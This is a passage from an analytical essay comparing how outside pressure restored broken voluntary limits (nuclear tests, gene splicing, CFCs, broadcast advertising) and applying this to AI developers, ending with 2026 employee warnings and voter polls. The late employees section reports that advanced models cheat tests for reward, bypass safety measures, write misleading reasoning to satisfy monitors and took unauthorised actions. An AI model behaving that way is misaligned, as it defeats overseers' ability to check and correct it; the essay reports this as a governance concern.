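The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing. Its government announced the decision on 31 August 1961, citing the deadlock in Geneva, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023). It tested a bomb the next day, so it must have prepared while the moratorium was still in force. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was under pressure from his military and in a confrontation with the West over Berlin, where East Germany had begun building the Wall in August. An official American chronology held by ICAAD, a human rights organisation,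 lists Soviet explosions of an estimated 30 and 50 megatons in October.

President Kennedy appealed to Khrushchev without success and ordered underground tests on 5 September. They began ten days later, and American tests in the atmosphere followed in April 1962. Britain joined in with little enthusiasm. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found that neither Britain's military nor its atomic scientists lobbied hard for tests, and that Britain's main reason was political support for the United States. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

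In *Working with the Adversary*, a study of cooperation between nuclear rivals, McDonnell (2023) argues that such arrangements last when neither side expects the other to gain more, leaders think in the long term, and cheating is hard to hide. The moratorium was weakest on the last condition. Other countries would quickly notice a large explosion in the atmosphere but might mistake a small underground one for an earthquake.

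### The quarrel over inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to ban every nuclear test. The United States insisted on inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto over the inspections. After the Soviet Union gave up the veto, they argued over how many inspections to allow each year. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960 and the United States proposed 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, but by the end of 1962 Khrushchev was willing to consider two or three again, and Kennedy was prepared to go down to six or even five.

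The American figure of 20 inspections a year came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors in Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If five of those 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 68% chance of catching at least one test with 20 visits, 23% with five, and 14% with three. Intelligence about where to look would improve these odds.

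On these assumptions, the last two visits in dispute mattered far less than the 15 the Americans had already given up. The original demand also rested partly on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, the US Air Force greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the numbers, but the work was so secret that the Americans took years to find the error. If the true number of tremors was half the estimate, ten visits would have worked about as well as 20.

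Khrushchev's deeper objection was to having inspectors in the country at all. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. Khrushchev also had some reason for suspicion, because Eisenhower hoped inspections would open Soviet society to foreign observers. McDonnell recommends inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating in time but not so intrusive that they become a way to spy. AI developers have a similar reason to keep rivals away from their trade secrets, though they might more easily accept an embedded evaluator who worked for none of those rivals.

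A ban on tests everywhere except underground avoided the problem, since each side could check on the other from outside its borders. John McCone, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, had proposed such a ban in January 1959, but Dulles had rejected it as politically impossible. Dulles feared that if the United States stopped asking for a full ban, the Soviet Union would break off the talks and blame the Americans. Public pressure, which had helped to start the negotiations, now discouraged a compromise. Eisenhower offered a ban limited to the atmosphere that April, and the United States raised the idea again in 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev refused each time.

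### Why he agreed in 1963

The return of atmospheric testing had revived the protests. On 1 November 1961, about 50,000 women marched in 60 American cities in a campaign called Women Strike for Peace. That month, scientists in St Louis published the first results from a survey of baby teeth that families had been sending in since late 1958. They found that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. Parents could now connect distant explosions with their own children's bodies without following an argument about deterrence.

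Governments outside the two alliances also pressed for a ban. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, describes eight non-aligned countries joining five from each alliance at the Geneva talks. In November 1962 the United Nations General Assembly called for tests to stop by January 1963. Such pressure could embarrass the nuclear powers but not force them to stop testing. In Hansard (1962), a British minister replied that "in the light of past events" his government would not accept another moratorium without controls.

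Public concern about fallout explains the 1958 testing moratorium better than it explains the negotiations for the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* says this concern finally forced the negotiations, which is too simple because they had been going on since 1958. Moore's conference paper on Britain's return to testing, *‘So sophisticated and so barbarous’*, also attributes the moratorium to worldwide diplomatic and scientific pressure. Moore argues that in 1961 and 1962 British politicians and scientists were more worried about the arms race than about the health effects that histories now emphasise.

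The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war and made both more interested in an agreement. But Khrushchev continued to reject a partial ban for about seven more months, during which the talks on inspections failed again. The crisis helps explain why the leaders kept trying, but something else must have made a partial ban acceptable.

Both leaders had reasons for wanting the treaty that had little to do with fallout. Kennedy wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In March 1963 he said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and his advisers were especially worried about China. Khrushchev feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. He had also fallen out with China's leaders. Averell Harriman, who negotiated the treaty for Kennedy, believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate them as the only government refusing to cooperate on such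 an emotional subject. Such a plan depended on outside pressure, since a refusal to sign would embarrass China only if the rest of the world cared about testing.

Private messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963 prepared the way for an agreement. Kennedy also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same. Once inspections were no longer under discussion, negotiators in Moscow settled the text in less than two weeks. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

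Most plausibly, the leaders' interests and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis determined when they signed, while fear of fallout did much to determine which tests they banned. Protesters could influence Kennedy through elections, but not Khrushchev, who needed his own reasons to sign. It is harder to say how much fallout mattered to the choice of a partial ban, because atmospheric tests were also the easiest to detect and the ones the military needed least.

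Public opinion counted for more in the Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority. Edward Teller, a leading weapons scientist, campaigned against the test ban treaty, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, could have defeated it. The Joint Chiefs supported it after Kennedy accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. By September, polls showed about 80% of Americans in favor, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave Women Strike for Peace some of the credit. He had wanted a ban himself, so he was sympathetic to the group, but the size of the majority is consistent with his account.

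### Testing moves underground

The three signatories never again tested in the atmosphere, and Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health. They cite a 2001 American government study which tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign and went on to hold 50 and 23 atmospheric tests respectively. Those tests added to the fallout, but the superpowers kept to the ban. Neither country was close to catching up, and the superpowers could keep improving their own weapons by testing underground.

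| Country | Tests of all kinds before the treaty | Tests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 330 | about 700 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |

Both countries averaged more tests per year between the treaty and their last tests in the early 1990s than they had before it. Underground explosions put much less strontium in children's teeth, so the treaty reduced the harm to bystanders and took away the campaigners' most alarming evidence, but it left the arms race in place. The movement for a complete ban shrank and did not revive until the Cold War was ending. Governments agreed on the text of a complete ban in 1996, by which time seismologists could reliably detect explosions above one kiloton. The United States and China signed it but did not ratify it, and American opponents still argued that nobody could verify it.

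## Gene splicing, CFCs and broadcast advertising

A regulator or legislature could overrule American biologists, chemical companies, cigarette makers and television networks, whereas no higher authority could punish the naval and nuclear powers for breaking a limit. AI developers are in much the same position as these scientists and companies.

### The biologists' moratorium

In 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford began the era of recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genes from different sources and put them into bacteria. Some colleagues feared that such bacteria might carry harmful genes out of the laboratory. Another biologist had already telephoned Paul Berg, also at Stanford, and talked him out of splicing a monkey virus into a bacterial virus.

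In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a moratorium on certain experiments until scientists could better assess the hazards. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, to draw up rules. About 150 people discussed the risks at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. On the day they finished, an NIH committee adopted their draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 history for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan said he knew of no violations while the moratorium was voluntary.

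The moratorium was easier to keep than an AI developer's promise to pause because it lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Berg's committee also included four other past or future Nobel prizewinners, so a young biologist who ignored the moratorium would have offended the most powerful people in the field.

Senator Edward Kennedy objected to leaving the matter to scientists. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, by Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, recounts that he thought those at Asilomar were making public policy "in private". He proposed a commission to study scientific breakthroughs, but the bill failed in the Senate.

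NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments, up to a level called P4, and weakened bacteria that were less likely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported, so private companies could ignore them.

### A city council steps in

Harvard was planning a special laboratory for this research, and a local newspaper had published an exposé. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded hearings. At the second, on 7 July 1976, it voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Nobody in Cambridge had broken a rule, which shows that outside pressure can arise without a breach.

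The council referred the question to a board of citizens, who heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25 more. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they unanimously decided the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, proposed an amendment to ban the research completely, but it failed. On 7 February 1977 the council adopted almost all of the board's recommendations. By then the council had delayed research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by seven months, according to The Economist's *One city's concern*.

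The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous experiments and treated each day of a violation as a separate offence. It also required researchers to get a city committee's approval before using a lower level of containment than NIH had required in June 1976, even if NIH had since relaxed its guidelines. AI safety frameworks have no equivalent, since the company that writes the rules can also loosen them.

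Cambridge Day credits the debate with the city's later biotechnology boom. That probably overstates the debate's effect, since the universities were already there, but the ordinance clearly didn't drive the industry away.

### The uncertified plasmid

Several laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin. They needed a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries a foreign gene into bacteria. NIH's rules required its director to certify each new plasmid before anyone used it. In mid-January 1977 an NIH committee provisionally approved one called pBR322 but asked for more data before certification.

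The news reached UCSF by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, took approval of the plasmid to mean permission to use it and began cloning the rat insulin gene. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone. On 4 February Ullrich's group learned that NIH had not certified the plasmid. They made no new clones, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had until at least 3 March.

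In mid-March department head William Rutter telephoned NIH's deputy director. Rutter later testified that he had meant to convey the fact but not "to create a need to disclose" it formally. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He cloned the gene again after NIH certified a different plasmid in April. At a press conference on 23 May, UCSF announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene without mentioning the earlier attempt.

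Nicholas Wade made the story public in *Science* on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the San Francisco group had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. Rivals can sometimes detect a broken rule from its results, but here the breach stayed hidden for months despite their suspicion. The Senate held hearings in November. The university and NIH investigated and took no further action.

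The breach endangered nobody. Tests that spring found pBR322 to be among the safest plasmids available, and NIH certified it in July. But a later patent dispute with the drug company Eli Lilly made the group's conduct look worse. In 1995 a federal judge found that the researchers had knowingly continued after learning of the problem and had used data from the forbidden plasmid in their published paper and patent. The judge also found that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate about commercial motives. The evidence included notes by Howard Goodman, the other laboratory director, of a March 1977 call to the biotechnology company Genentech: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The university disputed the findings, and its appeal was still undecided when Cook-Deegan wrote.

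### Why Congress passed no law

The secrecy lasted through the months when Congress was most likely to act. In March 1977, days after Goodman had learned for certain that his laboratory had broken the rules, protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum sang "We shall not be cloned". According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977), nearly everyone agreed that a federal law was coming, and only its scope and strictness remained to be settled. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over several years, but none became law. One would have extended NIH's safety requirements to private laboratories for two years, according to Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*.

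The bills failed mainly because the danger began to look smaller. Researchers showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm now thought the work was safe. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* describes them campaigning against the strictest provisions of a bill by Kennedy. In June 1977, 137 delegates to a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing the bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. NIH also added non-scientists to its committee, which answered part of the complaint about private policymaking. The San Francisco group's cloning of insulin drew attention to the benefits of the research, and so helped to defeat the bills while the group's breach of the existing rules was still secret.

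Kennedy's bill also ran into a dispute over whether federal standards should override local ones such as Cambridge's. Many senators wanted them to, but Kennedy was opposed. By June 1978, The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that he might withdraw the bill. He and Senator Adlai Stevenson had asked the health secretary to apply NIH's guidelines to all laboratories under an existing public health law, but the department had already opposed the idea.

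Cook-Deegan thinks the outcome might have been different if the breach had become known in the spring. Congress might have concluded that scientists couldn't police themselves, or that they had made an honest mistake and corrected it. He is glad that Congress did not pass a rigid law, because the feared hazards proved insubstantial and the research extremely useful. The case is awkward for people who hope that breaches will bring regulation, because the public learned of the breach after support for a law had begun to fade, and a law would probably have been too strict.

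NIH could punish researchers without new legislation because it paid for their work. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy without the required approval. Rumours spread among scientists, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department, and NIH cut off several of his grants. Cook-Deegan concludes that research moratoria generally work but that isolated individuals may violate them. That is less reassuring for AI, where the companies most tempted to break a limit lead the field and don't depend on federal grants.

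### DuPont's promise

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Ozone protects people from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer.

DuPont, the largest producer, made a promise much like an if-then commitment. In an advertisement in the *New York Times* on 30 June 1975, it said it was prepared to stop making the compounds responsible if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. The company told Congress much the same (Smith 1998). It did not say how much ozone loss would be enough, or who would judge the evidence. Two weeks after the advertisement, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper.

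The companies that bought CFCs acted first. In 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax stopped using them in its sprays, and others followed. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. By Smith's account, DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the world market.

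That experience helps explain why DuPont next argued that any further controls should be international. In 1980 it helped found an industry alliance to oppose more American regulation. Scientists then reduced their estimates of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, now known as the ozone hole. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had also sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and won a settlement that required the government to decide whether to act on domestic CFC production, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. In September 1986 DuPont said that it saw no immediate danger at current emissions, but that sustained high growth would cause significant ozone loss. It now supported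 an international limit. A year later, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required CFC cuts of about half by the end of the century.

### Four weeks in 1988

On 22 February 1988, Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger wrote to DuPont and challenged it to keep its pledge. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. He repeated the pledge but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

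Less than two weeks later, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists NASA had assembled, reported that CFCs had probably thinned the ozone layer by 2.3% between 1969 and 1986. On 24 March, 20 days after refusing, Heckert told the senators that DuPont would move towards a total phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* gives these dates. Experts at the time estimated that each percentage point of ozone loss could increase skin cancer by 5% to 7%, so a 2.3% loss might mean roughly 12% to 16% more cases.

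DuPont attributed its decision to the science, and the timing supports this. The Senate ratified the Montreal Protocol the same month, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, but DuPont had already backed the treaty. The panel's report was new and showed that ozone was disappearing over populated areas, where earlier models had predicted losses only in the long term. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, was the panel's only member from industry. When the report came out, he and a colleague recommended that the company cut production, and senior managers agreed within a week.

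Commercial interests, as well as the evidence, help explain why DuPont so easily gave up CFCs, which brought in $600 million a year. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, and profits on them were poor. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer companies able to make them. Dialogue Earth reports that the company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Montreal Protocol.

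Customers would not buy those expensive substitutes while cheap CFCs were still on sale. A producer that switched alone would lose business to one that didn't, as DuPont had learned from aerosols. An international limit removed that problem. Smith found that DuPont's research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, reached the company average only after the treaty was signed.

The commercial explanation has limits too. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away. One promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, and a rival might have found a better replacement first. DuPont was taking a risk, although Maxwell and Briscoe think it had already chosen its direction in 1986. A DuPont official later testified that nobody discussed money in the week of the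 decision. This could be true, since the company had worked out two years earlier that it could profit from abandoning CFCs.

The regulation DuPont expected mattered as much as the law already in force. Its officials foresaw that the panel's findings would bring stricter controls. The company's head of external affairs also argued that if DuPont didn't announce a phase-out, another producer would and get the credit. DuPont acted well before the American regulator. The head of the EPA didn't call for going beyond the Montreal Protocol until September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

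The senators' letter is the hardest influence to judge. DuPont denied that it played any part. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that when company officials visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had started the letter. The letter failed at first because Heckert refused. But it made him state publicly, just before the panel reported, that the evidence was not strong enough, which would have made a second refusal much more embarrassing.

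Most likely, the panel's report determined when DuPont changed its mind, while the treaty and the prospect of substitutes made the change affordable. DuPont's old promise gave the senators something to quote, but it had not stopped production in almost 13 years, because DuPont itself decided whether the evidence was good enough.

### What DuPont's rivals had to do

DuPont's announcement of March 1988 gave no date for ending CFC production. According to Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, the company soon set a goal of stopping by the turn of the century. In 1991 it moved the date up to 1996, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). It was still making CFCs in 1995 and said the American government had asked it to continue.

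The treaty did far more than the promise. Countries tightened it repeatedly, restricted trade in ways that pressured even those that hadn't joined, and created a fund to help poorer countries switch. By 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controlled, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, by Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018). Some of them helped run the effort, and they openly admire it.

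AI developers have less to gain from a similar agreement. The limit on CFCs created a market for a more expensive replacement that DuPont could sell to its customers. An AI developer that holds back its next model has only the current one to sell, unless customers or regulators start demanding safeguards that the leading companies can supply more easily than their rivals.

### Cigarette makers ask to leave television

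In 1969 American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on radio and television, under pressure from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. The FCC had required stations since 1967 to carry antismoking messages alongside the advertisements, and its *In the Matter of Amendment of Part* proposed a complete ban on cigarette commercials.

Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, spoke for all nine manufacturers before a Senate subcommittee on 22 July. He said they would stop advertising on air at the end of the year if the broadcasters agreed, and by September 1970 in any case. Time's *Tobacco* reported that they also asked for protection from antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors. The manufacturers feared that the broadcasters, who earned about $225 million a year from the advertisements, would sue for three times their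 losses.

The request makes sense if cigarette advertising mostly moved smokers from one brand to another. The nine companies were spending an average of $25 million each on broadcast advertising. A company that stopped alone would save that money but lose customers to the other eight. If all nine stopped, each would save the money and keep most of its customers. The companies could escape this prisoner's dilemma only by acting together, which the law made risky.

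They had other reasons to like the idea. Without cigarette commercials, broadcasters would no longer have to carry the antismoking messages, which seemed to be working, as sales per person had begun to fall in 1968. Mother Jones adds that Cullman expected a ban to protect the existing companies, because launching a new brand without television would be too expensive. Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI support regulation for a similar reason.

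The companies could have saved money, but the evidence that they would is weaker. They would have saved the full $225 million a year only if they spent none of it elsewhere. *Time* expected them to put more into coupons, contests and new brands. The chairman of American Brands predicted that the "battleground" would move to other media. Magazines and newspapers had earned only $50 million from cigarette advertising in the previous year, so they had plenty of room to sell more. Senators saw the same possibility, and according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, their bill allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, to act early if the companies moved to print so heavily that it became a "gross abuse".

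The companies' request for antitrust protection still deserved some suspicion. When a proposed tobacco settlement in the 1990s included an antitrust exemption, the FTC warned that manufacturers' profits could rise substantially. It estimated that they would keep about two-thirds of any extra revenue from closer coordination.

President Nixon signed the ban on 1 April 1970, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, and it took effect the following January. A law solved the companies' problem better than a private agreement, since none of them could cheat and nobody could accuse them of collusion. The industry also got concessions in return. The Senate bill barred states and cities from regulating cigarettes, and Mother Jones reports that the final bargain removed specific references to cancer from the warning label.

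The effect on smoking was uncertain. Britain had banned cigarette advertisements from television in 1965, and sales dipped before rising to new highs. In the United States, the ban also ended broadcasters' obligation to carry anti-smoking messages, which may have been reducing sales.

### Liquor on NBC

American distillers had voluntarily kept their advertisements off the air since 1948, but in 1996 their industry announced that it would no longer do so. By 2002, more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes and about 400 local television stations had carried the advertisements, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*. Some of the television stations ran them during popular network programmes. The national broadcast networks continued to refuse the advertisements.

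In December 2001, during an advertising slump, NBC broke with the other networks by accepting liquor ads. It began with responsible-drinking messages sponsored by Smirnoff vodka and planned to run ordinary liquor ads later. The network had already lobbied Congress, and TVWeek's *Liquor ads stir anger* (2001) called widespread opposition from lawmakers unlikely. But some of NBC's cautious supporters, including the chairman of the House committee that oversaw broadcasting, were ready to act if there was a public outcry.

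The American Medical Association, Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the national parent-teacher association and several churches objected to NBC's liquor ads, according to Baptist Press. Thirteen members of Congress warned NBC of tougher advertising rules. Then the leaders of both parties on the House and Senate commerce committees asked the network to reconsider. PBS NewsHour's *NBC to Stop Airing Liquor Ads* (2002) quotes NBC citing that request when it withdrew the ads on 20 March 2002, about three months after they started.

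An advertising executive whose agency represented liquor companies told the Los Angeles Times that NBC had hoped liquor ads would bring in more than $100 million in new revenue (*NBC's Plans for Liquor Ads Have Dried Up*, 2002). But congressional hearings on liquor might also have examined beer and wine ads, which brought the broadcast networks more than $1 billion a year. If NBC received a quarter of that, or $250 million, a 40% chance of losing it would have cancelled out the $100 million gain.

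This helps explain why the distillers met so little resistance in 1996. They had no existing broadcast advertising for Congress to threaten, and their advertisements ran on hundreds of separate stations, with no single company to blame. NBC was a famous national network with a profitable business at risk. The *Los Angeles Times* noted that the local advertisements had caused far less controversy.

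NBC's competitors may have helped too. The distillers' trade body accused the brewers of lobbying against the advertisements to keep television to themselves. By giving way, NBC also avoided a debate about beer that some of its critics wanted. Representative Edward Markey said the discussion would have been "a good thing". Campaigners went on to demand limits on all televised alcohol advertising, according to TVWeek's *Alcohol ad hangover* (2002), but they had lost their best target.

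The victory was small, because local stations and cable channels could still run ads for spirits and the networks' own limit later weakened. The Christian Science Monitor's *Curbing TV Liquor Ads* reported that brewers were still spending more than $1 billion a year on promotion, much of it for sweet malt drinks popular with teenagers.

### The cases compared

The table includes the naval and nuclear cases for comparison.

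| Case | Who broke the limit | Openly? | Who applied pressure | Lever | Time taken | What was restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship size, 1937–38 | Japan, which had not signed | No | Britain, France, United States | Freedom to build larger ships themselves | Nearly 5 months from their notes to a new limit | A looser limit, which Japan ignored |
| Nuclear tests, 1961–63 | Soviet Union | Yes, a day ahead | Protesters, voters, non-aligned countries | Elections and reputation, alongside the leaders' own interests | Nearly 2 years | A ban on all but underground tests |
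| Gene splicing, 1977 | Researchers at UCSF | No | A journalist, then senators | Publicity and the threat of a law | Nearly 8 months from the group's discovery of the breach to publication | Nothing new: the group had already returned to the rules |
| CFCs, 1988 | DuPont, in its critics' view | Yes | Scientists, senators, regulators | A treaty, expected controls and reputation | 20 days from refusal to promise, about 8 years to the planned end of production | A promise, then a binding phase-out |
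| Cigarette advertising, 1969–71 | Nobody: there was no limit yet | Not applicable | FCC, senators | Antismoking messages and a threatened ban | About 17 months from offer to ban | A new legal ban |
| Spirits advertising, 1996 | The distillers | Yes | Few people | Little to threaten them with | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Spirits advertising, 2001–02 | NBC | Yes | Campaigners, Congress | The risk to beer and wine advertising | About 3 months | The networks' limit, for a time |

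These cases probably make outside pressure look more effective than it is. Successful campaigns leave treaties, hearings and memoirs, while a limit that is quietly dropped may leave almost no record. Suppose 100 voluntary limits fail and outside pressure restores ten of them. If historians write about all ten successes but only one in ten of the 90 failures, a reader will find ten successes and nine failures. Pressure will seem to work more than half the time, when it works one time in ten.

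Secret breaches distort the record further. The San Francisco case is known because a reporter asked NIH about it, and nobody can count the laboratories that broke the same rules without a reporter noticing. Whether a case counts as a success also depends on the aim. The cigarette ban succeeded only if the aim was to get commercials off the air, and it may have suited the companies better than the public.

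Comparing two moments in the same case avoids some of this bias. DuPont's promise was the same in 1975 and 1988, but by 1988 the company had stronger evidence of harm, a treaty that bound its rivals and a better product to sell. The limit on spirits advertising failed in 1996 and briefly recovered in 2002, when the offender was more prominent and had more to lose. But several things changed at once in both cases, so neither comparison shows how much each change mattered.

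## Pressure from employees, voters and campaigners

The argument from open admission depends on enough employees, voters and campaigners caring to act, even though they cannot fine an AI developer or revoke its licence. The events of 2026 are the best evidence so far on whether enough of them do.

### Employees

A frontier developer can't easily replace the people who know how to train its models. They can put pressure on the company by quitting, refusing certain work or telling outsiders what they have seen. But a researcher who quits alone loses a salary and a stake in the company while colleagues finish the work. Training would have to stop only if many refused together, so employees face a collective action problem much like their employers'. Their power may also be temporary, because a company that automates AI research will need fewer researchers.

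Insiders' warnings in February 2026 hardly registered in the White House or Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). In July, employees of competing frontier AI companies issued a short joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It lists 1,171 signatories, though press reports in September put the number above 1,300. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It does not ask for a slowdown yet, and the signatories did not threaten to refuse any work.

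The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement put little pressure on a chief executive who had signed it. It was more useful for showing each company that senior people at its rivals also wanted a way to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

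The September warnings were much blunter. Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

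Coxon had given up his equity, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, which officials had accused the companies of. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action. Giving up money doesn't prove that a forecast is right, though. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility.

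Coxon urged other researchers to demand different conditions instead of quietly carrying on because "it's happening anyway". By late November there was no sign of a mass refusal to work. Nolan reported that growing concern was part of the reason Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But OpenAI said it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

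On 24 November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Researchers had not found a way to control these models reliably. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

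Her sources gave two technical reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to collect the reward, which can include bypassing safety measures. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving, but the most advanced models now show less of it and sometimes write a misleading version that satisfies the monitors.

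OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the responses Axios printed, neither company disputed the account. However, the sources were anonymous, and the views of two dozen people don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

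Employees and executives were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but outsiders would learn less about what the models could do, and the company could still use them to speed up its own research. Such a policy would resemble the 1963 treaty that moved nuclear tests underground. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in its response: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

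### What voters say they want

Most Americans tell pollsters they favour tighter limits on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 76% said safety was their top priority for AI and 12% said innovation. Even among Republicans, 73% chose safety.

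Neither result shows what people would sacrifice for the limits they favour. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* cites a September poll by Data for Progress in which 68% backed a more demanding policy that combined a pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence. Team Human campaigns for a slowdown, so it had reason to choose a favourable figure.

Far fewer people put AI first. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) give the pre-election results. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Adam Mills, Newsweek, 2026) reports the result from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to influence AI policy, gives the exit poll figure.

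| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding their vote, free choice | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% picked AI |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% picked AI data centres |
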